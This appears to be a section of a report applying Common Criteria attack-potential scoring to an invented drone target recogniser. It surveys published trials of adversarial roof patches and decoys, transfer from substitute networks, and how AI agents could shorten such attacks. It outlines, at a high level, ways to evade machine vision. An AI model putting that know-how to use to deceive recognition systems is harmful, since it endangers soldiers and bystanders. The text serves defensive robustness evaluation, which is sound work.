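Suppose a drone's target recogniser searches for military vehicles from above, and an opponent wants to hide vehicles from it with a printed pattern on their roofs. This invented example shows how the scale would work, not how well any real weapon resists attack. In the car industry, *Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) has already used the same five factors to rate attacks on vehicle cameras.

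| Factor | What the opponent needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months to design, print and test the pattern | 7 |
| Expertise | An expert in attacks on image recognition | 6 |
| Knowledge | Details of the drone's camera that the developer shares with partner firms under a non-disclosure agreement | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 28 observed flights over plain and patterned vehicles within a month | 4 |
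| Equipment | A test drone with a comparable camera, and rented computers | 4 |
| Sum | | 24 |

The sum of 24 lies in the High range, so the recogniser resists attackers of Moderate potential. It could meet AVA_VAN.4 but would fail AVA_VAN.5. The sum is one point short of Beyond High, and evaluators may choose values between the steps. An evaluator who gave 5 points for access instead of 4, perhaps because the opponent risks losing vehicles during the tests, would therefore pass the same recogniser at AVA_VAN.5.

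### What counts as a successful attack

The lowest-scoring successful attack decides the verdict, so evaluators first need a definition of success. A layman can hide a truck under a camouflage net in minutes, which would score 0. If that counted as an attack, no recogniser could earn a rating. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* that cheap ways to hide vehicles and build decoys already exist, so a printed pattern is mainly interesting if it works better than those.

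The security target could deal with this by comparing the recogniser with a person. In the example, it requires the recogniser to find at least 80% of the vehicles that a trained observer can see in the same images. A net that hides a truck from both the observer and the recogniser doesn't violate this requirement. The opponent's pattern does, because it leaves the vehicle visible to the observer but lowers the recogniser's detection rate from 90% to 45%.

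Evaluators would still have to test ordinary camouflage, since it may confuse a network more than a person. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) covers recognising military vehicles under foliage, netting and multispectral camouflage. In its pictures, the main difficulty is telling similar types of vehicle apart, not finding them. The security target might also require the network to identify the type correctly. If a few branches then made it mistake a howitzer for a tank when an observer could tell the difference, a layman could break the claim with an attack rated at 0 points, and the 24-point pattern would no longer matter.

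Any object on a vehicle's roof can disturb a recogniser a little. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) tested each optimised roof decal against a control of the same size. In their simulations, the optimised decals made four object detectors lose between 2.9% and 6.8% of the vehicles, and the controls between 1.1% and 4.9%. Between half and nine tenths of the effect came from having something on the roof. An evaluator who left out the control might award 6 points for expertise to an effect much of which a layman could achieve with a plain sheet of vinyl.

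### What physical trials found

The published trials described here mostly used publicly available detectors trained on civilian images. None tested an attack on a weapon, and their results conflict.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed a decal and photographed it on two die-cast model vehicles. They took 21 pairs of photographs, with and without the decal, from distances that corresponded to their simulated altitudes. The detector never lost the vehicle. If an attack fails in all *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is

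1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 13.3% for 21 trials. Their simulation had predicted 12.1% for views from nearly overhead, so the photographs neither confirm nor contradict it. The decal did work in one of two usable pairs taken from closer up. The researchers warn against applying the 13.3% limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the research institute RAND, fixed a printed patch to the roof of a Jeep, laid others along its route, and hired a drone photographer to film it in the Californian desert, mostly from about 120 metres. In earlier computer tests, the detector trained on the most similar images had an average precision, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, of 0.71. A small patch cut this to 0.14 and a large one to 0.02, while random patches of the same sizes left it at 0.71. In the desert footage, the team found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

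The failure is weaker evidence of resistance than it looks. One of the small patches was created using images in which it would have been 48 metres wide on the ground, but the printed version was 1.2 metres wide. The team suspected that this change of scale was the main problem, and found that even on a computer, shrinking a patch by about a tenth could remove its effect. They also report having limited computing power and engineering time, though they conjecture that even far greater resources would not produce a patch that works in a wide range of conditions.

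In an earlier and more successful trial, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021), printed patches were put on or around three real cars, which were filmed from above. The detector's average confidence that a car was present fell by between 25% and 80%, depending on the car and the conditions. For the same white car, it fell by 80% in the shade on a side street but only 25% in a sunny car park. These percentages aren't success rates, because a drop in confidence hides a car only if it takes the confidence below the level at which the system reports a detection.

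*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) repeats the field measurements from the 2021 paper, which it credits, and adds new computer tests, so the two papers should count as one field trial. Patterns placed around a car did best in the computer tests, while patterns on its roof generally did better outdoors. Evaluators who ranked attacks by computer tests alone could have chosen the weaker one for field testing.

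Tests on scale models give the most favourable results for attackers. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026), the detector missed every camouflaged model car, but the cars were only 180 mm long and the researchers considered their sample too small for the usual accuracy measure.

Distance probably explains part of the disagreement. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, a decal fooled one image-segmentation model, which labels each pixel, in 69% of cases from 19 to 30 metres and in 4% from 50 to 63 metres. It also stopped working when the camera viewed it from more than 60 degrees off vertical. An attack score for a recogniser therefore means little without the altitudes and angles at which the drone searches.

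### Time and expertise when AI agents do the work

The 7 points for time in the example depend heavily on who does the work. Suppose the opponent spends three weeks writing and correcting software, two weeks on computation and three weeks on outdoor tests. AI agents, programs that can write and run code with little supervision, might reduce the software work to two days, and renting more computers might reduce the computation to three days. The outdoor tests would still take three weeks, because agents can't control the weather or get permission to fly. The total of 26 days would be worth 4 points instead of 7.

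The saving is limited as long as the opponent has to test outdoors. Simulation could reduce the need for outdoor tests, but the trials above show how far computer results can differ from field results. The published experiments give little information about calendar time, so the division into weeks is a guess. An evaluator would need records of how long each stage took, with and without agents.

Berghoff and colleagues noted in 2020 that the degree of automation determines how much manual work an attack requires. The CEM has no separate factor for automation, so evaluators have to account for it in the other factors. Automation reduces elapsed time. It may also reduce the expertise required, because an agent that anyone can use for a small fee arguably lowers a score just as a free attack program does. If only selected organisations can use the agent, an evaluator could instead treat it as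 specialised equipment.

That choice can raise the score. Under a note to the annex's table, an attack counts as needing bespoke equipment if distinct steps need clearly different test benches of specialised equipment. If the evaluator treats the restricted agent and the test drone as two such benches, equipment rises from 4 points to 7. With the shorter time also counted, the total is again 24, although the opponent finishes in less than half the time.

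Public code also reduces the skill an attacker needs, but by less than one might expect. Du and colleagues published their code, and Hartnett and colleagues used an open-source attack toolbox on one desktop computer. The toolbox was enough to defeat detectors on a screen but not in the desert. A proficient person's ability to run the software matters less than their ability to find out why a printed pattern fails.

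Shrestha and colleagues' first attack on one type of network did no better than an unoptimised decal. They then found that their own optimisation had gone wrong. After they changed two parts of the method, the attack succeeded 5.6 percentage points more often than the control. With less skill, an attacker might have given up after the first result, and an evaluator might have reported the network as resistant.

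The example therefore gives 6 points for expertise. An evaluator could give 3 if someone had published a method that reliably works outdoors, or if there were evidence that a proficient person with an AI agent can diagnose such failures. None of these trials compared attackers with and without agents.

An improvement in agents could lower a recogniser's rating without any change to the recogniser. In Breier and Hou's car example, a published procedure similarly moved the score by more than the width of a range.

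### Knowledge when a substitute will do

*Security of the Image Processing Pipeline for Camera-based Sensing in Autonomous Vehicles* assigns points for knowledge according to whether an attack is white-box, grey-box or black-box. The CEM assigns them according to how secret that knowledge is, so a white-box attack on a detector that anyone can download scores 0 for knowledge, even though it requires knowing the whole network. The same attack on a weapon whose weights only a few people can access would score 11.

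An opponent may not need those weights. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes camouflage patterns optimised against one public detector and tested on others from the same family. On computer-rendered people wearing the patterns, average precision fell by a mean of 0.37, with falls from 0.18 to 0.51 depending on the detector. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise reports that patches developed on two detectors worked against others.

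These conditions favour the attacker, at least in the Fraunhofer tests, where all the detectors were trained on the same public image collection. A weapon's recogniser might have been trained on secret images taken with a different camera. Transfer can also be weak between closely related networks. One of Shrestha and colleagues' decals gained 15.2 percentage points over the control on the network it was designed for, but only 3.2 points on a related one.

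An attack developed on a substitute is therefore less likely, or less certain, to succeed, which the CEM doesn't count. If evaluators consider only whether the attack can work, the knowledge score falls from 3 points to 0 once one pattern developed on a public detector also defeats the weapon. The example keeps the 3 points because it assumes the opponent needs details of the drone's camera to make a good enough substitute. The developer would have to support that assumption with tests using substitutes, since a secrecy label on the documents doesn't show that an attacker needs the information in them.

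### Access through captured drones and observed flights

The window of opportunity concerns the opponent's access to the recogniser, which it can get by capturing a drone or by watching which vehicles the drones find. The opponent has unlimited access to its own vehicles, so it can paint them at any time.

An opponent who tests a pattern by watching the weapon needs to see many flights, because detection varies from one flight to the next. To confirm that the pattern reduces detection from 90% to 45%, with 5% significance and 80% power, the opponent needs about 14 flights over patterned vehicles and 14 over plain ones, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. If evaluators count each flight as a unit, the total of 28 falls between 10 and 100, so access is rated moderate. Confirming a smaller drop, from 90% to 80%, would take nearly 400 flights, which counts as difficult and scores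 10.

An opponent could instead paint its vehicles without testing whether the paint fools the recogniser. Access would then score 0, and the total would fall from 24 to 20. The defender gets no credit under the CEM for the opponent's resulting uncertainty, because the table has no entry for the attacker's confidence that an attack will work.

Capturing a drone changes several factors. Access falls to 1 point if one or a few units are enough, and knowledge falls to 0 if the opponent can read what it needs from the unit. Extracting the network might take a hardware specialist as well as an expert in machine learning, which would raise expertise to 8. With the same time and equipment, the total is 20. This is lower than the total for the original attack, so the new attack would determine the verdict if it worked.

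Smartcard evaluators assume that attackers can buy cards, and the makers of a weapon that is likely to crash or fall into enemy hands should similarly assume that attackers can get one. A security target might instead include the assumption that nobody captures a working unit. Evaluators would accept this as a condition of the environment, and the certificate would stop applying once a unit was lost in enemy territory.

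### Equipment for physical trials

Published trials have needed little special equipment. Woo and Lee used a workstation with one consumer graphics card. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a road test in which the attackers printed a patch on A4 paper, attached it to a pedestrian's chest and filmed with a phone from a slowly moving car. The detector recognised the person holding a blank sheet with more than 90% confidence but failed completely to recognise them with the patch. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used printed patterns on 1:24 scale cars.

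Cheap equipment doesn't always produce a working pattern. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), two detectors identified clean objects with average confidences of 0.96 and 0.98. Patches designed on a computer and then printed lowered these only to 0.88 and 0.93. The opponent therefore has to test in realistic conditions, which for a drone means flying a similar camera at a similar height.

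In the example, a test drone and rented computers score 4 points for equipment. The annex counts hundreds of linked computers as specialised equipment, so 4 is reasonable for a large rented cluster. If one desktop computer and a commercial drone are enough, equipment scores 0 and the total falls to 20, which is still High. Tests would be harder if the recogniser also used infrared, because the opponent would need an infrared camera and materials that work at those wavelengths.

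Some constraints fit none of the rows. Du and colleagues left out some combinations of car, lighting and movement because of constraints such as civil aviation approval and staff availability. An army has its own pilots, test ranges and airspace, so these constraints would hardly delay it.

The definitions of equipment also suit private attackers better than armies. The annex defines standard equipment as readily available to the attacker, but bespoke equipment as not readily available to the public. An army may have many military infrared cameras that the public cannot buy. One evaluator could score them as standard, for 0 points, and another as bespoke, for 7. In the example, the first score would give a total of 20 and the recogniser would fail AVA_VAN.5, while the second would give 27 and it would pass.

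### How far the score moves

The table compares the original score with the scores for other plausible versions of the attack. Each row gives the points for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, in that order.

| Version of the attack | Points | Sum | Potential required | Highest component met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 | 24 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| The work takes a third month | 10 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 | 27 | Beyond High | AVA_VAN.5 |
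| AI agents shorten the work to under a month | 4 + 6 + 3 + 4 + 4 | 21 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| AI agents also replace the expert with a proficient person | 4 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 4 | 18 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| Proficient person, public knowledge | 7 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 | 18 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
| Captured drone | 7 + 8 + 0 + 1 + 4 | 20 | High | AVA_VAN.4 |
| Weights leak, but the opponent must still solve the outdoor problems | 7 + 6 + 0 + 0 + 4 | 17 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.3 |
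| Weights leak, and published tools do the rest in a week | 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 4 | Basic | None |

The same network can therefore receive anything from no rating to the highest one. Some of the spread comes from facts an evaluator can check, such as whether the weights have leaked. The third month, however, may only mean that the laboratory's team worked slowly. The CEM calls for the worst case, but a laboratory with little experience of such attacks cannot reliably judge how fast a better team would be.

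The 4-point row assumes a leak and also that the opponent can do without outdoor tests, which the desert trial makes doubtful today. If the opponent has to solve printing, distance and lighting alone, the score is 17. Those physical difficulties account for 13 of the points, which would disappear for everyone once somebody published a method that overcomes them. A developer that relies on the score of 17 therefore depends on public research it can't control.

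Expertise and knowledge matter most for a claim at AVA_VAN.4, since lowering both by one step is enough to make the claim fail. The evidence on them is also the least settled, because public code and substitute networks may reduce both at once. The original 24 points would be hard to defend unless the developer had tested what a proficient person can achieve with a public detector.

### Patterns that work only some of the time

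The CEM sorts attacks into those that succeeded and those that didn't. A pattern that hides a vehicle on 55% of flights fits neither group well. It would be of little use to someone who has to get a single vehicle through unseen, but an army with 100 vehicles might find it very useful.

In biometrics, extra attempts help an attacker with a fake finger, who needs only one success, but extra observations make it harder to hide a vehicle, which has to escape recognition every time. If a pattern hid the vehicle in 69% of individual images and the images were independent, the chance of escaping ten in a row would be about 2.5%. But images from one flight show the same vehicle from similar angles, so a pattern that works in the first may well work in the others. Evaluators would therefore have to measure success per flight, at the drone's real altitudes, rather than per image.

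The biometric measure, which gives the best fake's success rate at a given attack potential, could fill much of this gap. For the recogniser, it would be the share of visible vehicles missed on a flight with the most effective tested pattern within a given potential. In the example, a certificate might state that the recogniser misses 10% of vehicles without an attack, 20% against the best Basic pattern and 55% against the best High one. The last two figures would need a control for the effect of a plain object on the roof.

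Measuring small rates takes many flights. Evaluators need to see a pattern fail in 59 out of 59 independent trials to conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate is below 5%. Shrestha and colleagues estimate that they would need around 100 usable pairs of photographs to distinguish their simulated 12.1% from zero.

### One pattern against every drone

Drones of the same model normally carry the same network, so a pattern that fools one will probably fool them all. The general scale doesn't account for this, but the smartcard scale's separate exploitation points partly do. The example scores 16 for identification on the smartcard scale (5 + 5 + 2 + 1 + 3). If a layman can then print the pattern and apply it to another vehicle within a day, exploitation scores 5 (3 for time and 2 for standard equipment). The total of 21 means the recogniser resists attackers only up to Enhanced-Basic,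 one level lower than on the general scale.

Sixteen points of preparation protect the drones until the pattern exists, and after that each additional vehicle costs only 5.

A pattern for a whole fleet of vehicles is harder to make than one for a single image. Shrestha and colleagues compared decals on the same 24 simulated images. A printable decal designed for all vehicles and altitudes succeeded on 42% of them, while decals tailored to each image succeeded on all 24. They call the tailored result an upper bound rather than a real attack, because an attacker can't know the exact image in advance. Evaluators should therefore score a fleet-wide pattern by its own success rate, not by the best result on a single image.

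### Decoys that cause a wrong engagement

An opponent can also make the recogniser detect a vehicle where there is none. In computer tests by Hartnett and colleagues, patches often produced many false detections within their own area, and in some images they also suppressed detections of real vehicles nearby.

A missed truck means the drone's operator loses a target, while a false detection may waste a munition or direct it at a civilian vehicle. The CEM's score measures only the attacker's effort, so both kinds of attack can score 24 points. Repeated looks also help an opponent who is trying to cause a false detection. If a decoy fools the recogniser in 10% of independent looks, the chance that it does so at least once in ten looks is 65%.

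Biometric testing already distinguishes impostors from people who want to avoid recognition, and evaluators could use the same distinction to report separate rates for decoys and hidden vehicles. Neither the biometric scales nor the smartcard scale gives points for harm, so the security target would have to list engagement of the wrong target as a separate threat and specify a stronger attacker for it. Even then, the people most at risk may be bystanders, who have no part in deciding how strong that attacker should be.

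### Retraining

A developer may retrain the recogniser every few weeks on new pictures. If the opponent needs two months for the attack and the network changes every month, an evaluator might rate the window of opportunity as "None", by analogy with the annex's example of a key that changes weekly.

The analogy is poor, because a new key is unrelated to the old one, while a retrained network has usually learned from much the same images. The Fraunhofer patterns also worked on detectors with different designs, so they might well work after a monthly update. An evaluator could test this by trying old patterns on the new network. If they still work, retraining adds nothing to the score.

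Retraining can also be a defence. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a way of training aerial car detectors to resist roof patches. One of the two attackers it considers doesn't know which defence the developer used. Resistance to that attacker is easier to claim, because an attacker who learns of the defence can adapt to it. Keeping a weapon's training method secret would add points for knowledge only until someone disclosed it.

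The smartcard and biometric adaptations don't solve the problem that each retrained network is a new product. The smartcard rules reduce the points for a technique as it matures, but they are written for a chip that stays the same. A fingerprint reader's error rates apply only to the tested version. If a laboratory needs three months to evaluate a recogniser and the developer retrains it every month, the certificate will cover a network that the drones no longer use.

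## What could a weapons programme do with such a rating?

### Does a state opponent make the rating useless?

The main objection to rating a target recogniser like a smartcard is that weapons face states, which can do more than an attacker of High potential. On this view, a rating that stops at High gives a weapons programme no useful information.

Weapons don't always face states. An army may buy a drone to fight another army and then use it against a militia. But weaker opponents can use attacks that a state developed. *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, notes that states may use other groups as proxies, which then gain tools they could not have built. A roof pattern is especially easy to pass on, because anyone with the file needs only a printer.

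States can exceed High, but so can a lone expert. One expert who works for more than six months with public information, free access and an ordinary computer scores 19 + 6 = 25 points in the CEM, which is Beyond High. The highest possible sum is 57, so "Beyond High" includes everyone from that expert to an intelligence agency with years to work, and a claim at AVA_VAN.5 does not cover any attacker in that range.

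The conclusion still doesn't follow, because a state capable of a difficult attack will prefer an easy one. According to the Defense Science Board, the most capable attackers use the simplest methods that achieve their aim, partly to avoid exposing their best techniques. The US Department of Defense's red teams, testers who play the opponent, invariably got into its networks with methods from the lowest two of the board's six tiers. The same reasoning applies to target recognisers, although those tests were on computer networks. A state that can hide a truck with a 4-point pattern has no reason to spend months on a 24-point one. A low rating is therefore a concern against any opponent, even though a high rating is reassuring only against opponents with limited means.

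A state also cannot buy everything an attack needs. It can hire more experts, but if it tests a pattern by watching drones, its testing depends on how often they fly, and it may have only weeks before an offensive. The table compares the roof pattern's 24 points with the scores of three invented opponents, each based on the most that opponent could bring to each factor.

| Factor | Pattern needs | Patient militia | Army with one month | State in a long war |
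|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 7 | 19 | 4 | 19 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Knowledge | 3 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Sum | 24 | 32 | 26 | 57 |
| Can develop the pattern | | No | No | Yes |

All three opponents are Beyond High, yet only the state can develop this pattern. The militia has a year and hundreds of flights to watch, but it lacks the expert, the camera details and the test drone. The army lacks a second month. The sum conceals this because it lets an opponent's surplus on one factor make up for a shortage on another. A more accurate rule is that an opponent can carry out an attack if it has enough of every factor:

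nᵢ ≤ pᵢ for each factor i,

where nᵢ is what the attack needs and pᵢ is what the opponent can supply. Evaluators have to apply this rule to every version of the attack they can think of. If AI agents shortened the work to 26 days, for example, the time would fall to 4 points and the army could develop the pattern too.

The factor profile also shows which points a state can remove through espionage. The Defense Science Board describes "staggering losses" of design information from the department and its contractors, and says such information can shorten the development of countermeasures by years. Suppose a second recogniser also scores 24, but 11 of its points come from weights that only a few people can access (2 + 6 + 11 + 1 + 4). If a spy obtains everything the attacker needs to know, the first recogniser falls to 21 points and still meets AVA_VAN.4, while the second falls to 13 and meets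 only AVA_VAN.2. A programme that expects espionage should prefer the first, although both originally score 24.

The objection is strongest for a weapon that a leading state has years to study. The rating can reveal weaknesses in such a weapon's recogniser, but it cannot establish that the recogniser is good enough. The board concluded that no test can prove a system secure, and that protecting every military system against the most advanced attackers was neither feasible nor affordable. It recommended reserving the highest protection for selected forces, such as 20 designated aircraft out of a fleet of hundreds.

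### Effort scales that defence already uses

The board's six tiers describe attackers by what they can do.

| Tier | Attackers |
|---|---|
| I | People who use malicious code that others wrote |
| II | People who build their own tools for publicly known weaknesses |
| III | People who discover and use unknown weaknesses, often to steal data for sale |
| IV | Well-funded criminal or state teams that do the same in an organised way |
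| V | States that create weaknesses in products during design, manufacture or delivery |
| VI | States that combine cyber attacks with their military and intelligence services, on a large scale |

The step from Tier IV to Tier V matters most for a weapon, because the attacker starts planting weaknesses rather than looking for them. The board's example is a Soviet operation in which a modified part in 16 IBM typewriters transmitted nearly every keystroke from the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. Even after an allied service alerted the Americans, about 25 engineers working six days a week needed X-rays to find the part. A similar attack on a recogniser might plant a chip that fails on a chosen signal, which a rating based on patterns in front of the camera would not cover.

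Like RAND's categories of attackers, the tiers provide no method for scoring an attack. The National Security Agency's *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) comes closer by defining three levels of assurance that nobody has tampered with a custom or programmable chip, and grading the attacks that each level must withstand. The agency measures cost relative to a state's resources, which directly counters the claim that state effort exceeds the scale.

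| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One available point, such as a network connected to the internet | One difficult point, such as a person with a security clearance, or several available ones | Several difficult points |
| Technology | Public tools and published research | Not public, but possible to build with little risk of failure | Feasible, though perhaps nobody has built it |
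| Investment | Up to about 6 person-years | Up to 50 person-years | A national priority |
| Effect | Disables or subverts the system | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Control | The attacker chooses the target and the moment | Affects some systems, which the attacker can't choose | Blind, with an unpredictable outcome |

Each level includes the attacks of the levels below it. The National Security Agency has kept the scheme up to date, and its *DoD Microelectronics* (2024) contains a revised guide to Level 1 for programmable chips.

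| CEM factor | Defense Science Board tiers | Chip assurance levels |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Years at the top tiers, otherwise not stated | Combined with staff numbers as person-years |
| Expertise | The main difference between the lower tiers | Part of technology and investment |
| Knowledge of the product | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Window of opportunity | Internet access up to Tier IV, supply chain and spies above it | Number and difficulty of access points |
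| Equipment | Tools, and a nominal budget for each tier | Part of technology |
| No matching factor | Number of simultaneous operations | Value of the effect, and control over it |

The CEM scores calendar time, so attacks that take the same number of person-years can get very different ratings. Six person-years could mean 72 people for a month or 12 people for six months. If the team includes experts in different fields, the CEM gives 4 + 8 = 12 points for time and expertise in the first case, which is Enhanced-Basic, and 17 + 8 = 25 in the second, which is Beyond High. Which rating applies depends on how well the work can be divided, so a military scale should record both the number of people and the time.

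The agency's two measures of usefulness would help separate attacks with the same CEM score. A cheap decoy that draws fire onto a vehicle the opponent chooses would be a Level 1 threat, because it subverts the weapon on demand. A pattern that slightly lowers detection would matter only at Level 3. But the levels concern tampering during manufacture and supply, not adversarial inputs, so applying them to a recogniser is an analogy.

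They also differ from a vulnerability analysis in that a chip reaches a level when the programme has applied an approved list of protections, and keeps it while those protections stay in place. A similar list for learned components would be hard to justify today, because published defences for language models have often failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### What military guidance requires of testers

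US guidance already requires adversarial tests of AI in weapons. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in realistic conditions. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, as target recognisers usually do. It does not yet apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning.

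Tests of survivability and lethality must include "counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Evasion means deliberately trying to deceive the system, including with printed patterns and decoys. The manual defines extraction as using AI to retrieve information from data, whereas security researchers usually mean stealing a model or its training data. Two test teams could therefore run quite different extraction tests.

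The manual gives testers much of the access they need. They hold back an independent set of test data that the developer never sees, and this set must include examples unlike the training data. Acquisition contracts should give them the network's design and trained parameters, so that they could run the white-box attacks a Common Criteria laboratory would want for a recogniser evaluated at a high level.

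The manual doesn't specify how hard testers should try, or the time, skill level or budget of the attacker the system should withstand. One team could spend a week on a published patch, another could spend six months developing its own, and both could report that they had tested evasion. A programme could fill this gap by including an attacker profile in its test plan, without changing the manual.

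The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests while a system is still in development. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has since added a manual on cyber testing, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), which took effect on 25 February 2026. The manual requires teams independent of the developer to use representative enemy tactics, informed by current threat intelligence, and to test fielded systems again after certain changes.

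"Representative" is closer to an attacker profile than a list of techniques alone, because it ties the test to a real opponent. But the manual's general requirements do not define it in terms of hours, skills or equipment. They also concern attacks in cyberspace, so a test team might decide that physical attacks, such as paint on a truck, are someone else's responsibility.

### Choosing the required level

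A programme that wants to state attacker effort has to decide how much effort to specify. *Methodology for Sectoral Cybersecurity Assessments* (Andrukiewicz, Atallah and colleagues, 2021), written for ENISA, describes a way to do this for civilian sectors. The organisations in a sector first identify what they need to protect and how bad the loss would be. They then add intelligence about likely attackers, including their access, resources, skills and goals. The resulting risk determines how much security and assurance each product needs, with attack potential as the link between the two.

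In the National Security Agency's approach, an official instead sets a level for the whole weapon according to the damage its failure would do to the country. The programme may then lower the level for less critical parts. In a Level 3 system, a part whose failure would cause only partial, acceptable degradation needs Level 2, and a part whose failure would have a negligible effect needs Level 1. But a networked part cannot have a lower level than another part that trusts its output.

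This last rule matters for a recogniser. A developer could argue that the recogniser is less critical than the weapon's release mechanism because a person confirms each target. If the release mechanism acts directly on the recogniser's output, both should have the same level. If a person decides whether to release the weapon, the argument depends on whether that person looks at the image or only at the label on the screen.

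The two methods can be combined. Suppose a programme expects a regional army that can devote two months, one expert and a test drone to hiding its vehicles, as in the worked example. That army could mount a 24-point attack, so the programme would need AVA_VAN.5. For decoys that cause a wrong engagement, the programme might assume a stronger attacker with six months, several kinds of expert, confidential design documents, moderate access and bespoke equipment. That profile sums to 17 + 8 + 7 + 4 + 7 = 43. No component of the standard covers it, so the programme would have to write its own requirement. An American programme would have to do so in any case, since the US certification scheme no longer lets developers choose an assurance level.

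If no recogniser can meet the requirement, a second safeguard may help. Andrukiewicz and colleagues suggest that a basic protection in a cheap device and a stronger one in the system behind it can together withstand a capable attacker. On a drone, the second safeguard could be a heat sensor or a person who examines the image. The combination works only if no single trick defeats both. A painted decoy may fool the camera but not the heat sensor, while one with a heater could fool both.

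### A model claim

The following claim is invented, and describes a recogniser that has done better than the one in the worked example.

| Part of the claim | Content |
|---|---|
| Component | Recogniser version 4.2, with its weights, detection threshold, image processing and camera |
| Requirement | Finds at least 80% of the vehicles that a trained observer can see in the same images |
| Environment | Daylight, open ground, altitude of 100 to 150 metres, camera within 30 degrees of vertical |
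| Attacker profile | Two months, one expert in image recognition, camera details shared with partner firms, up to 99 observed flights, a test drone and rented computers. No captured drone and no access to the weights |
| Attacks tried | Eight roof patterns developed on substitute networks, with plain sheets of the same size as controls |
| Result within the profile | The best pattern hid the vehicle on 6 of 60 new flights, or 10%, with a 95% upper limit of 19% |
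| Known attack outside the profile | A pattern developed with the real weights hid the vehicle on 24 of 40 flights, or 60% |
| Expiry | Six months after the tests |
| Void if | Anyone retrains the network or changes its threshold or camera, an opponent may have captured a working drone, the weights leak, or a published method makes such attacks much easier |

The component entry lists more than the weights because an attacker or a careless update can change the recogniser's behaviour while the weights stay the same. Smith and colleagues include changed thresholds and swapped model files among the ways to subvert a learned component.

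The laboratory chose the best pattern in earlier trials and then measured it on 60 new flights, with one vehicle in each. If it had relied on the trial results, a pattern that came first by luck would look better than it is. The 19% limit applies to this pattern only, and a ninth pattern within the same profile might hide vehicles more often.

The 60% result is a residual vulnerability, and a buyer should see it. It shows how much the claim depends on keeping the weights secret, and why the capture of a drone voids the claim. Since a capture can go unnoticed, the programme should treat any drone lost over enemy territory as captured unless someone saw it destroyed.

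For a drone that flies into its target, this condition would stop holding soon after first use, so its attacker profile should include capture from the start, even though the recogniser in the example would then fail. The claim as drafted suits a reusable drone that patrols the owner's side of the front.

Retraining also voids the claim, and a full search takes too long to repeat for every monthly update. The programme could replay the old patterns on each new version, spend a week adapting the best of them, and then issue a weaker claim, stating that the search was shorter. Replaying alone would be misleading, since the new network might resist the old patterns and still be easy to fool with new ones.

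The Department of Defense manual already requires programme managers to decide in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, and they could use the list of events that void the rating for this. The expiry date covers changes that no one notices, such as an opponent's unpublished progress. The six-month period is a guess. EU certificates last up to five years, but a smartcard chip changes less often than an AI system.

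### Beside an acceptance test

Before buying a recogniser, a programme will also test it without any attack. Suppose it misses the vehicle on 15 of 300 test flights, in conditions sampled from the missions the programme expects.

| | Acceptance test | Attack claim |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 300, without patterns | 60, with the best pattern found |
| Vehicles missed | 5% | 10% |
| 95% upper limit | 7.6% | 19% |
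| Applies to | Missions like those sampled | Opponents within the attacker profile |
| Leaves out | Deliberate deception | Undiscovered patterns and stronger opponents |

Multiplying the two detection rates to get a single figure (0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%) would count ordinary failures twice, because the 60 flights with a pattern already include vehicles that the recogniser would have missed anyway.

A weighted average avoids the double counting. If a share *q* of the vehicles carries the pattern, the expected share of missed vehicles is

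q × 10% + (1 − q) × 5%.

With a tenth of the vehicles painted, this gives 5.5%. But the opponent decides *q*, and will paint more vehicles once it learns that the pattern works. For the weaker recogniser in the worked example, which misses 10% of plain vehicles and 55% of patterned ones, the average is 14.5% if a tenth of the vehicles carry the pattern and 55% if all do. The programme cannot work out which figure to expect from any sample of past missions. Planners can still use the formula to see how much they would lose at different values of *q*, as long as nobody presents one of those results as the recogniser's reliability.

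The two results also call for different decisions. If ordinary misses are too frequent, the developer can collect more training pictures. If the attack result is too weak for the expected opponent, the programme can add a second sensor, protect the weights better or keep the drone away from that opponent. With only a single combined figure, the programme could not tell which of these to do.
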